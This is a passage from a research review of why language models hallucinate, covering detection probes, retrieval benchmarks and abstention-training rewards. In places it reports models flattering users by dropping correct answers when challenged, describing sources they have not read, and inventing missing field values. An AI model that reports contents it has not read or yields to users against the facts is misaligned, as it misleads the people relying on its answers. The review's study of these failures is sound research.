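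In the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model, the classifier was right about 84% of trivia answers and, without further training, 72% of biomedical answers and 96% of answers about invented things. A classifier using the same number of randomly chosen neurons was right about 65%, 62% and 58%. The method transferred less well in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where it was right about only 43% of answers about invented things, worse than with random neurons.

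Gao and colleagues then increased and decreased the activity of the chosen neurons. Increasing it generally made models more likely to accept false premises (such as that cats have feathers), abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and follow harmful instructions. They conclude that the neurons encode a general tendency to comply with the user, which includes answering without knowing. On this reading, the classifier partly detects a model's tendency to answer even when it lacks the knowledge, and some hallucinating models do have the information that should have stopped them.

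A retest weakens that conclusion. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model and a medical version of it. Detection still worked, with AUROC between 0.61 and 0.97 depending on the model and the questions. But 19 of the 22 neurons they selected in the general model were closely correlated with neurons they had not selected, and a different statistical method selected at most a quarter of the same neurons. The information seems to be spread over many neurons, and the classifier's selection among them seems somewhat arbitrary.

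Switching the neurons off did not make the general model more truthful either. Its accuracy on trivia fell from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when the researchers intervened on random neurons from the same layers. Cavus and colleagues treat the extra one-point drop, which is statistically significant, as evidence that the neurons affect the model's answers. The result does not support suppressing the neurons to cure hallucination.

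### Obscure facts and invented ones

If models decline to answer when a name is unfamiliar, they should do better on things that don't exist than on things they have barely encountered. Fan and colleagues tested this with 350 short questions, separate from their benchmark of long conversations. In art and in academic research, they wrote 50 questions about obscure real items and 50 about invented ones, using the same templates for both. One question asked for the dimensions of "Surface 6", a real work by the artist Abir Karmakar. Another asked which gallery represents "Fragments of the Lost Meridian" by Aisha K. Belmonte, an invented work by an invented artist. The obscure research papers all had fewer than 50 citations.

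The models abstained more often on the invented items and hallucinated more often on the obscure real ones. Only the 200 questions on art and research allow a direct comparison, because the other 150, on history, geography and science, mixed obscure facts with invented ones. Bang and colleagues had observed something similar in their own tests with non-existent things.

Fan and colleagues suggest that an invented item leaves no consistent trace in a model's training, while an obscure real one often leaves some. They call partial familiarity a "dangerous middle zone". A guess about a real painting could be right, so training that rewards right answers can encourage a model to guess. The circuit in Haiku points to a more mechanical possible explanation, that a faint trace of the name is enough to weaken the refusal but not to supply the answer. Nobody has yet traced that circuit on questions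 like these.

A model may also decline to answer because it has learned to recognise titles that sound invented, without assessing its own knowledge. A better test would compare its responses to titles of obscure real works and equally plausible titles that artists considered but never used.

Success on invented items is a poor guide to how a model behaves on ordinary questions. People rarely ask about paintings that never existed, and often ask for a detail about a real but little-known person, company or court case. These are the questions where a model is most likely to recognize the subject but lack the answer.

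### What an imperfect signal costs

Yona and colleagues accept that models have some signal but conjecture that it is too weak to separate truths from errors cleanly. They point out that much of the encouraging research measured calibration rather than discrimination.

In a review of published AUROC values for discrimination on realistic factual questions, most were between 0.70 and 0.85. Farquhar and colleagues scored answers by semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning varies when a model answers the same question repeatedly, and got an average AUROC of 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. Other researchers found a maximum of 0.79 for GPT-4 on medical questions, and 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini on biographies.

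To work out what such values mean in practice, Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, of which 25% were wrong. They gave each answer a confidence score, drawn at random from one of two overlapping distributions:

*correct answers: Beta(1.8, 1.0), which leans towards high confidence*

*wrong answers: Beta(1.0, 1.3), which leans towards low confidence*

They then adjusted the scores to be almost perfectly calibrated, so that any remaining difficulty would come from the overlap. The AUROC was 0.71. Finally, they withheld answers that scored below a cut-off, and raised the cut-off until the model answered only 5% of all questions wrongly. This also withheld 52% of the correct answers.

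Out of 100 questions, such a model would start with 75 right answers and 25 wrong ones. After the cut, it would give 36 right answers and 5 wrong ones and decline the other 59 questions, 39 of which it would have answered correctly. Better discrimination lowers the cost:

| AUROC | Correct answers withheld | Correct answers left, per 100 questions | Share of the given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
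| 0.71 | 52% | 36 | 12% |
| 0.85 | about 28% | 54 | about 8% |
| 0.95 | under 5% | over 71 | under 7% |

The last column stays above 5% because the simulation counts errors as a share of all questions, including those the model declines. A user who sees only the answers would want no more than 5% of those answers to be wrong. Meeting that stricter limit with the two distributions above would mean withholding about 97% of the correct answers, because wrong answers are fairly common even at high confidence.

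These figures depend on the shapes that Yona and colleagues assumed, and two models with the same AUROC can lose very different shares of their correct answers for the same reduction in errors. Suppose a model can perfectly identify 60% of its errors but can't distinguish the other 40% from its right answers. Its AUROC is 0.8. It could cut its errors from 25% of questions to 10% without losing any correct answers, but getting from 10% to 5% would mean losing half of them. Yona and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the whole curve of errors against correct answers, since a single number doesn't show this difference.

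The earlier experiment in which Gemini 3 Pro answered each SimpleQA question twice gives one point on a real curve. Withholding answers that disagreed removed about 14% of the model's correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Treated as a yes-or-no signal, agreement between the two answers has an AUROC of about 0.77, which is within the range that Yona and colleagues consider inadequate. It still removed most of the errors with a moderate loss of correct answers. But about 13% of the remaining answers were wrong, and comparing two answers could not catch them because Gemini had given the same wrong answer both times.

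Yona and colleagues compare leading models on SimpleQA-Verified. Most answer nearly every question and make many errors. The models that make few errors decline many questions, so none combines high accuracy with few errors. This could mean that models can't recognise their errors, or that developers haven't trained them to use the signals they have.

They describe an AUROC of 0.95 as far higher than any reported for questions that depend on knowledge. Cavus and colleagues have since reported 0.97 on biomedical questions, but their task was easier. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none. They also counted refusals as incorrect, so their classifier may partly have learned to recognise refusals. The same method reached only 0.63 on questions from Google searches.

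### Errors made with certainty

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025), Simhi and colleagues report that models sometimes answer wrongly with high certainty even though they have the right answer. They found such errors in large models too, and conclude that the errors are a distinct and robust group, not just noise. Existing methods that rely on uncertainty failed to address them. Certainty also matched correctness less well in instruction-tuned models than in models without that training.

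Neither side's simplest explanation fits these cases. The model can produce the correct fact, so the error does not come from missing knowledge. Rewarding the model for declining when its certainty is low would not help, because its measured certainty is high even when it answers wrongly.

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, study "stubborn hallucinations", errors that a model repeats every time it answers a given question. They propose that a fact learned from many contexts should survive small changes to the model's weights, while an error memorised from sparse or noisy text should depend on the weights having almost exactly their current values. In optimisation terms, the fact sits in a "flat" minimum and the error in a "sharp" one.

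Measuring sharpness directly takes too much computation for everyday use, so they approximate it. They take the model's answer, pick out the name in it, and compute the gradient, which describes how changes to the weights would affect the probability of that name. They then add a little random noise to the numbers that represent the question and compute the gradient again. The score is

*S = ‖g‖ × (1 − cos(g, g′))*

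where *g* is the first gradient, *g′* is the gradient after adding noise, ‖*g*‖ is the size of the first, and cos is close to 1 when the two point in nearly the same direction. A high score means that the gradient is large and a small disturbance turns it. In a direct check, sharpness was on average 2.5 times as great for stubborn errors as for facts.

Liew and colleagues had two Llama models answer each question five times and kept only the questions with consistent answers, right or wrong. On three sets of factual questions, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.58 to 0.71, and their own method had 0.70 to 0.78. The gap was widest for the newer Llama model on one set, where their method scored 0.78 and semantic entropy scored 0.59. So a model can carry information about its errors even when its answers are consistent.

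That result is important for people who believe the signal exists, but at these scores, removing most errors would still mean discarding many correct answers. The method may also flag rare facts as hallucinations, because a model often memorises a rare fact from one or two sources, which leaves it in a sharp minimum too. Liew and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the caution is desirable in high-stakes settings. But users most need help telling truth from error when facts are rare, and a detector that treats rarity as a sign of falsehood would withhold many true ones.

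### Confessing to misconduct but not to mistakes

Yona and colleagues find further support in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025), by Joglekar and colleagues. They describe it as showing that training can get a model to confess to intentional violations of safety rules, but that this ability did not carry over to hallucinations. They infer that hallucination is more than bad behaviour, because a model can't learn to report an error that it doesn't represent internally.

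The difference between the two tasks makes this plausible. A model that has broken a rule can often find both the rule and its own action in the text it is working from. But if it has given a wrong birthday, nothing in that text shows the error, so it would need some other sign.

But a model's failure to confess a hallucination doesn't prove that it had no internal sign of the error. The Gemma model that Ferrando and colleagues studied tended to say that it knew unfamiliar names while its internal features marked them as unknown. Such a model might fail to confess because its training had not connected the internal signal to what it says about itself. To support the conclusion that there was no sign, researchers would have to look inside a model trained to confess and find nothing that distinguishes the hallucinations it fails to report.

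### Whether better probes would find the truth

Some people think the signal is there but hard to read. They can point to the hidden knowledge that Gekhman and colleagues found, where a probe ranked a correct answer first although the model almost never gave it. They argue that training rewards models for representing what is true, and that current methods are not yet good enough to extract it. Probes have improved, and those that Liew and colleagues compared gave widely different results on the same questions.

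Yona and colleagues reply that this view assumes a single representation of truth that covers every rare fact. They doubt there is one, because probes that work on one kind of question often do badly on another. The evidence is mixed. Cavus and colleagues trained classifiers on each of their three question sets and tested them on the other two. The classifiers beat chance in every combination, though that is a low standard.

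The cause of an error determines what a probe can find. When a model has stored a fact but failed to recall it, something inside the model favours the right answer, and a better probe might find it. When the model never stored the fact, a probe cannot find the right answer, but it could still detect that no stored fact supports the model's answer, much as the "unknown" features do for names.

Falsehoods that a model has learned as fact are hard to detect. A model can learn them because the training text repeated a common mistake or because training merged two separate links into one. Such a falsehood might look just like knowledge. The model's weights contain no record of the world to check it against, and a falsehood learned from many sources might not be sharp in the sense of Liew and colleagues. Better probes could therefore improve discrimination a good deal and still leave errors that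 no probe can detect.

Researchers could measure the size of that remainder by testing a leading model on questions about rare facts. These would need to include questions the model gets right only some of the time and questions it always gets wrong, since those two groups most often cause trouble. Researchers would train the probe on some subjects and test it on others. They would also compare it with a predictor given only the question, because an obscure name is a good hint that the answer will be wrong, and a probe that had only learned to spot obscure names would reveal nothing about what the model knows.

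If a probe passed this test with an AUROC of 0.95 or more, and could cut errors from 25% to 5% of questions while losing few correct answers, the conjecture of Yona and colleagues would be wrong. A failure would be harder to interpret, because a better probe might still succeed. For models with public training text, such as Olmo, researchers could check what that text contained on the questions where the probe missed an error. If it mostly contained the same falsehoods, only an outside source could have corrected the model. If it mostly contained the right answers, it would be worth continuing to look for the signal.

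## Whether giving the model documents or web search ends hallucination

A search engine can often find a fact that a model never stored, which no probe can do, so search can test the retrieval account. If models state falsehoods only because they lack the right fact or can't recall it, they should stop when given that fact. They almost entirely stop on short questions with a single answer, but search helps less when a model has to explain at length what its sources contain.

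### How a document reaches the model

In the basic form of retrieval augmentation, a developer splits a collection of documents into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the system converts the question the same way, finds the passages with the most similar numbers, and adds them to the prompt. In web search, the model usually writes the query itself. It gets back links and short extracts, and may open some of the pages or search again before it answers.

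A model given documents or web search no longer needs to have stored the fact, though its weights don't change. Search works equally well for encoding failures and recall failures, so success with search doesn't show which caused the original error. The system still has to find the right text, and the model has to read it correctly and notice if the answer isn't there.

### Short questions with one answer

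Fan and colleagues report that GPT-5 with thinking and web search answered 95.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly, and that an older search model based on GPT-4o reached 90%. Without search, GPT-5-mini got at most 22% right in experiments by Kalai and colleagues, and the newer Gemini 3 Pro got 71%. An estimated 3% of SimpleQA's questions or answers are faulty, so 95.1% is close to the highest possible score.

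This is strong evidence for the retrieval account on questions like those in SimpleQA. They ask for facts that have one undisputed answer and don't change over time, so the model usually needs only to find one good page and copy a name or date from it.

Long answers are not necessarily harder to get right. On LongFact, whose questions call for long answers about well-documented topics, the GPT-5 models hallucinated in only about 1% of cases even without search. Fan and colleagues wanted a test that would stay difficult for models with search, so they combined long answers with specialised subjects and checked every answer against its sources.

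### A test that reads the sources

The HalluHard benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. One legal question is whether a court can admit testimony that a mechanic accused of assault had said the night before that he was going to visit his mother 1,000 miles away. Half of the research questions come from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from papers with 5 to 30. All the papers date from 2023 or earlier, so they could have been in the models' training data.

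Another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Every question includes an instruction to cite a source for each factual claim. To limit cost, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions in each subject except programming and checked up to five claims per reply, or at most 1,500 claims per subject for each model.

An automated judge then looks for the source of each claim. It can search up to five times, open web pages and PDFs, and pick out the most relevant passages. It first checks whether the source exists and matches the citation, then whether the source supports the claim. A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. In one example, a model cited the SimpleQA paper correctly but said the benchmark covers "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

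Programming answers rarely cite sources, so the judge checks the whole reply for software packages or functions that don't exist. For example, a reply might call read_jsonl from pandas, a data library that has no function of that name. One such error makes the whole reply count as a hallucination.

A claim fails HalluHard's test if the cited source supports only part of it, and even a true claim fails if the source doesn't contain it. HalluHard's rates therefore don't measure how often claims are false. Fan and colleagues exclude retrieval errors from their definition of hallucination, but the judge checks only the claim against its source, so a claim that rests on a badly chosen page also fails.

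To check the judge, two postgraduate students spent around ten hours assessing just over 120 claims from ten research answers. The judge agreed with them on 97.0% of references and 87.9% of decisions about content, while the students agreed with each other on 92.5% of the content decisions. Errors of this size should not hide large differences between models, but they make the exact percentages less certain.

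### What search changed

Fan and colleagues tested two models with and without web search. The table shows the percentage of claims that failed or, for programming, the percentage of whole replies that failed. GPT-5.2 ran with thinking on, at its default setting.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 with search | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.5 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
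| Research papers | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

Search halved the average for Opus and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2. Missing or unreachable information therefore causes a large part of the problem, at least when models have to cite sources. But around a third of what the models produced still failed, a very different result from the one on SimpleQA.

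Two rates rose with search, GPT-5.2's on law and Opus's on programming. With about 1,500 claims or 600 replies per test, differences of two or three points could easily be due to chance. Most of the increase for Opus came from Elixir, a less common programming language, where faulty replies rose from 35 to 48 out of 150. It is safer to conclude that search made no clear difference in these two cases. Even that would be surprising if missing facts were the main cause of the errors.

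### Real sources that do not support the claim

Fan and colleagues reported wrong references and unsupported content separately for the research questions. With search, GPT-5.2's wrong references fell from 28.1% to 6.4% of claims, while its unsupported content fell only from 73.8% to 51.6%. For Opus, wrong references fell from 38.6% to 7.0% and unsupported content from 83.9% to 29.5%.

The two kinds of failure overlap, because a claim with an invented reference usually has unsupported content as well. Subtracting the wrong references from the total failures leaves the claims that cite a real source which doesn't support them:

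| Model | Wrong reference (%) | Real source, unsupported claim (%) | Supported claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 28.1 | 47.2 | 24.7 |
| GPT-5.2 with search | 6.4 | 46.2 | 47.4 |
| Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 45.4 | 16.0 |
| Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 22.6 | 70.4 |

For GPT-5.2, search nearly doubled the share of supported claims but hardly changed the share that misreported a real source. For Opus, search halved the misreported share. Without search, a model has to recall a paper's title, authors and year from memory. Search results supply these details, so it makes sense that wrong references became rare, but a model needs more than the search result to report what the paper says.

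Part of the problem was that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, and Fan and colleagues say the models could not open PDFs directly from the links they retrieved. A model may therefore have found the right paper but seen only its title and a short extract. The judge, which could read the whole paper, then marked the details the model gave as unsupported.

A model that cannot open a PDF but describes it anyway has two problems. It lacks the information, which fits the view that hallucination is a retrieval failure, but it also reports contents it has not read. Letting it open PDFs would fix the first problem, and training it to report only what it has read would fix the second.

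Opus also cited encyclopedia-style pages far more often than GPT-5.2, which more often cited research papers. Fan and colleagues think this probably explains the difference in unsupported content. If so, Opus may have a lower rate because its sources are easier to open and summarise, rather than because it reads better. Such sources suit a user who wants a correct overview, but not one who needs to know what a particular paper found.

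### When the model's own errors become its source

Snowballing may explain why hallucinations became more common in the later turns of the conversations on law, research and medicine. The whole conversation goes back into the prompt at each turn, so a false statement in the first reply becomes part of the prompt, as a retrieved document would.

Most models repeated few of their early wrong references, though. In research conversations without search, Opus repeated 10 of 256, while GPT-5.2 with thinking off repeated 34 of 166. An invented finding can still cause later errors even if the model doesn't repeat the reference attached to it.

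The follow-up questions may also have become harder. In the legal conversations, the simulated user is instructed to ask a specific question focused on particular precedents, cases or principles. A more specific question needs finer detail, which a model is more likely to get wrong even if its first reply had no errors. An experiment could separate the two explanations by correcting the first reply before asking the same follow-up questions.

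### Law as an early warning

Some companies that sell legal research tools were among the first to advertise that retrieval would avoid or eliminate hallucinations. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which answer questions from large databases of cases and statutes. The tools did better than GPT-4 without a legal database, but they still hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions.

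In legal research, an AI tool may retrieve a passage that matches the words of the question but comes from a court whose decisions don't apply, or from a case that a later court overruled. The tool then cites a real case for a rule that is not the law, and a lawyer who checks only that the case exists will miss the mistake.

Those tools are now old, but HalluHard took most of its legal questions from the same study. Even with a general web search, models released at the end of 2025 made many unsupported legal claims: 33.0% of Opus's legal claims and 35.6% of GPT-5.2's failed. We can't tell from these figures whether the technology has improved, because Magesh and colleagues scored whole answers, while HalluHard scored single claims by a stricter standard.

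### Failures with documents in hand

A wrong document can be worse than no document. Mallen and colleagues, whose questions about rare subjects helped start the retrieval account, gave GPT-3 davinci-003 a retrieved passage for each question and compared its answers with those it gave from memory. Retrieval turned 17% of the answers from wrong to right and 10% from right to wrong. The passage contained the answer in 88% of the cases where retrieval helped, but in only 14% of the cases where it did harm.

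Better search engines reduce this kind of harm, but they don't stop the model from misreading the right page. It may take a number from the wrong row of a table or drop a condition that limits a finding.

A model can also answer from what it learned in training instead of the text it is given, as in the path reuse that Dai and colleagues observed. This could happen when a document contradicts something the model has seen many times. If a company's new policy gives customers 45 days to return goods and most policies in the training text give 30, the model may answer 30 even though the search found the new policy.

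In the remaining case, the documents are on the right subject but don't contain enough information to answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Sufficient Context*, separated this case from the others by checking whether the retrieved text contains enough information for a definite answer. A wrong answer despite sufficient text means the model misused the text. If the text is insufficient, the model should decline unless it can answer reliably from memory.

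They found that the larger models of the time, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, answered well when the context was sufficient, but often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining when it was not. Smaller models often hallucinated or abstained even with sufficient context. Gemma, one of the smaller models, mostly abstained when it had no documents, and answered wrongly 10.2% of the time. When it had related passages that were insufficient to answer the question, it answered wrongly 66.1% of the time.

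That result resembles Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake about Andrej Karpathy's papers. In both cases the model had material related to the question but not the answer. A retrieval system that always returns its closest matches, however poor, will often put a model in this position.

### Newer models and missing answers

More recent tests suggest that models can often tell when a document lacks the answer but don't always act on it. *Calling the AI bluff*, published by Earn Honest Dollar, a marketplace for AI services, describes a September 2026 test with 42 pairs of web pages. One page in each pair shows a detail such as the current price, and the other leaves it out. Both contain a decoy, such as an old price ("Was $493.00"). When the page lacks the detail, the model should leave the field empty.

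Without further instruction, 16 models filled in a field whose value was missing from the page 70.7% of the time. The rate fell to 20.2% when the prompt told them to leave such fields empty and not to guess. Gemini 3.8 Flash went from 14 made-up fields out of 36 to one, and GPT-5.6 Sol went from 30 to 6. The pages and models were the same both times, so most of these errors came from how the models responded to missing details, not from failing to detect that they were missing.

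The test ran each model only once, and its 36 pages are too few to rank models with similar scores. Giving the nearest available price may also be a reasonable response to a request for a price, unless the prompt rules it out. The scores cover only pages where the detail was missing, so they don't show whether the instruction also made models leave out details that were there.

Commercial extraction tools did not reliably solve the problem. Given the same instruction, Firecrawl, a paid service, still invented values for 24 of 36 fields, more than any of the 16 models working from the plain text of the page. Evidently, the system built around a model can make it less cautious than it would be by itself.

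Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, last updated in August 2026, reports more encouraging results. It tested models with 204 questions about measurements that a long document did not contain. Claude Fable 5, running as an agent, never invented evidence. GPT-5.5 avoided doing so 98.1% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4% of the time. The best current models can evidently avoid inventing an answer when a long document lacks one, although this may be harder when the page contains a plausible wrong answer.

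### When to search and what to trust

Yona and colleagues distinguish between storage and control. Search solves the storage problem because the model no longer has to hold every fact in its weights. Control remains a problem because the model must still decide when to search, when the results are good enough, and how far to trust them if they conflict with what it learned in training. These decisions all depend on how confident the model should be in its own answer, so a model with search still needs a measure of its uncertainty.

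They add that ordinary tests don't detect this weakness. A model that searches for everything and copies the result can score 95% on SimpleQA without being able to tell what it already knew. The problem shows only when the search tool fails or returns something odd. They therefore want tests of search systems to penalise a model for looking up facts it already knows and for accepting a source that contradicts well-founded knowledge, even if its final answer is right.

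Results from Mallen and colleagues suggest how much a system could gain by searching only when it helps. GPT-3 answered 24% of the questions correctly both with and without the retrieved passage, another 10% only without it, and another 17% only with it. Its score was therefore 34% without searching and 41% when it always searched, and it would have been 51% if the system had made the right choice every time. Always searching added 7 points, and choosing perfectly would have added another 10.

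As a simple substitute for such a system, Mallen and colleagues searched only when the subject's popularity was below a cut-off. This worked better than always searching or never searching, and it roughly halved the cost of using GPT-3. The cut-off was set outside the model, so the method didn't depend on the model's estimate of its own uncertainty. Yona and colleagues consider rules of this kind a poor replacement for that estimate. Popularity is also a cruder guide to when to search now that leading models have stored many rare facts but recall them unreliably.

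Yona and colleagues cite four studies from 2025 and 2026 as showing that current search agents lack awareness of what they know and systematically search too much. They also call searching too little dangerous, but the evidence they cite is about searching too much. Searching too little is harder to notice, because a test that scores only the final answer doesn't distinguish the resulting errors from other wrong answers. It would produce errors like GPT-4o's summary of a famous paper instead of the one behind a link.

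Always searching is a good option where search is reliable. The simulated model of Yona and colleagues had only a weak signal of doubt, so it had to decline 59 of 100 questions to cut its errors to 5. If it had searched on those 59 instead, and search gave the right answer 95% of the time, it would have answered about 92 questions correctly, compared with 95 if it had searched on all 100.

A weak signal is therefore much more useful for deciding when to search than when to decline, because losing a right answer to an unnecessary refusal is worse than spending some time and money on an unnecessary search. In this example, using the signal avoids 41 searches but loses three right answers, so a developer who cares mostly about accuracy would ignore it and always search.

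Search fees are also small. When Fan and colleagues ran their judge on ten replies containing about 120 claims, the searches cost around 11 cents. Most of the expense came from the model that planned the searches, read the results and reached the verdicts. Users also wait while a system searches and reads, and this delay matters more for a quick question than for a legal memo.

Constant searching causes a more serious problem when the results are poor. Wrong pages can mislead a model that would have answered correctly, as happened with a tenth of Mallen and colleagues' questions, and documents with too little information may encourage it to guess. For some questions, such as a private person's birthday, there is no page to find. Fan and colleagues expect obscure facts to remain difficult because new ones keep appearing.

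Even a system that always searches still has to handle pages that contradict the model's own answer. If it always uses the page, one false page can turn a right answer into a wrong one. If it always keeps the model's answer, search can't correct the model's mistakes. To do better than either rule, the system has to estimate how reliable the page and the model each are on that question.

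## Whether models can be trained to abstain or to admit doubt

If models state falsehoods mainly because training rewards them for answering, changing that reward should reduce falsehoods even if the model learns no new facts. Developers can train a model to decline questions it would probably get wrong, or to give a confidence level with its answer. Both approaches work to some extent, but they depend on the model's imperfect signal of its own uncertainty.

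### A test that counts abstentions

To judge such training, researchers need a test that shows whether a model knows less or only guesses less. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes one built at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The original version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. A program based on GPT-5 wrote them from authoritative sources, and each has one short, exact answer. One asks for the heat content of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place (24.8). The models can't search, and the prompt tells them that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly.

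A grading model marks each answer as correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) or not attempted (*a*). Two scores follow from the counts:

*net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)*

*hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)*

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, counting only the questions it didn't get right. This is different from the share of its answers that are wrong. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and has a hallucination rate of 86%. It gave 43 wrong answers and abstained 7 times, so 46% of its answers were wrong, and its net score is 50 minus 43, or 7. With the same knowledge and a rate of 28%, it would give 14 wrong answers, abstain 36 times and score 36.

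Press reports from mid-2026 gave roughly these two rates for real models, with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 86% and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 at 28%. GPT-5.5 was not short of knowledge, since it had the highest accuracy, 57%, in a ranking from Artificial Analysis.

Models that know the same amount can guess at different rates. In the first results, from November 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each answered 39% of the questions correctly. Grok 4 had a hallucination rate of 64%, or about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions, and GPT-5 had a rate of 81%, or about 49.

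Because the net score deducts one point for an error, a guess raises the expected score only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models in that first ranking. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest a half-point deduction for a future version, under which a guess would raise the expected score if its chance of being right were above one in three. In practice, no model declined more than 58% of the questions.

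### What a hallucination rate of 4% means

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced AA-Omniscience v1.1, a revised test with 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis, the revision removed questions that had become too easy and the 600 that were already public, corrected faulty questions and added new ones, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

The following month, Voss (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Google's new model had the lowest rate of any model that answers at least 45% of the questions correctly. That condition excludes models that decline almost everything. On the original test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page at one point listed MiniCPM5-1B as having the lowest rate, at 1%. A model with about a billion parameters is unlikely to have stored many of the facts tested, so it probably declined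 nearly every question.

The 4.2% also applies to only one setting of Carbon. Artificial Analysis' leaderboard for *AA-Omniscience v1.1* shows 4% for Carbon with medium reasoning, while its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reports 11% with high reasoning. The difference fits the earlier evidence that more thinking can make a model more likely to answer.

The table gives results per 100 questions on v1.1. The published accuracy, hallucination rates and net scores are enough to calculate its other figures, to within rounding.

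| Model and reasoning setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% | 4% |

Fable 5.2 has the highest hallucination rate in the table but gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5, because it has fewer gaps in its knowledge. The two Gemini models give far fewer wrong answers than either and decline to answer much more often.

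The Gemini models decline selectively. Argon was right on about 96% of the questions it answered. If it had chosen which questions to decline at random, it would have been right on about 96% of those too. That is implausible, because it would put Argon far above Fable 5.2, which leads the accuracy ranking with 79%. Argon must be declining mostly where it would have been wrong, so it has a useful signal of when its answers are likely to be wrong and acts on it.

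It is harder to say whether Google's models have a better signal than their rivals. To match Carbon's results by declining more questions, Opus 5.5 would have to withhold about 73% of its wrong answers and only 11% of its right ones. A yes-or-no signal that separated them this well would have an AUROC of about 0.81, which is within the usual range for published methods. Opus 5.5 might therefore be able to match Carbon with a signal no better than those researchers can already extract. In that case, Carbon's advantage would come from how Google trained it to behave, as the boundary account predicts.

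Telling Carbon to answer every question, as Kalai and colleagues did with GPT-5-mini, could settle this. If its accuracy rose only from 58% to 60%, it had been declining almost no questions that it could answer correctly, and its choices would have an AUROC of about 0.93, close to the 0.95 that Yona and colleagues consider necessary. If its accuracy rose to 79%, it had been withholding more than a quarter of its right answers, and the AUROC would be about 0.76, which is ordinary.

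The test now affects how companies compare their models overall. Artificial Analysis combines nine evaluations into an Intelligence Index, in which accuracy on AA-Omniscience v1.1 counts for 10% and the hallucination rate for 5%. For a model with Carbon's results at high reasoning, an extra guess raises its index score only if the guess has at least a 58% chance of being right.

But the hallucination rate is a poor target for a model that knows a lot. If Fable 5.2 replaced one of its abstentions with a right answer, its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, but its hallucination rate would also rise, from 12 in 21 to 12 in 20. The index would fall slightly with these weights. The net score doesn't have this problem, because a right answer always adds a point.

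### Rewards that make abstaining pay

Unlike a benchmark, which influences which model a developer releases, a training reward changes the model directly. *TruthRL*, a 2025 paper by Wei and colleagues, uses reinforcement learning with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. These are the same values as in the net score, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above 50%.

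The method, called GRPO, has the model attempt each question several times and compares each attempt's reward with the average. Attempts that score above the average become more likely, and those below it become less likely. Suppose that of eight attempts at a hard question, one is right, six are wrong and one is "I don't know". The table shows how far each kind of attempt scores above or below the average under two reward schemes.

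| Attempt | Right-or-wrong reward | Three-way reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +0.875 | +1.625 |
| Wrong answer | −0.125 | −0.375 |
| "I don't know" | −0.125 | +0.625 |

With the right-or-wrong reward, training discourages "I don't know" as much as a false answer. This is probably part of why ordinary reasoning training makes models less willing to abstain. If every attempt at a question is either wrong or an abstention, the right-or-wrong reward gives them all zero, and the model learns nothing from that question. The three-way reward still favours the abstentions over the wrong answers.

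Wei and colleagues report that, across four sets of knowledge questions, their reward reduced hallucinations by 28.9% and raised a combined truthfulness score by 21.1% compared with the right-or-wrong reward. The gains appeared both with and without retrieved documents. They support the boundary account because changing the reward gave the model no extra source of facts.

The method also sets the same confidence threshold for every user. A model trained this way should answer when it is 51% confident and abstain when it is 49% confident. Someone looking for ideas might welcome a 30% guess, while a pharmacist might want no answer below 99%. A developer can raise the penalty for errors, but each penalty still gives the model only one threshold.

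### Rewards for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues avoid a fixed threshold in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Their method, RLCR, asks the model to give an answer and a number for its confidence, *q*, between 0 and 1. The reward is

*R = y − (q − y)²*

where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The subtracted part is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate forecasts.

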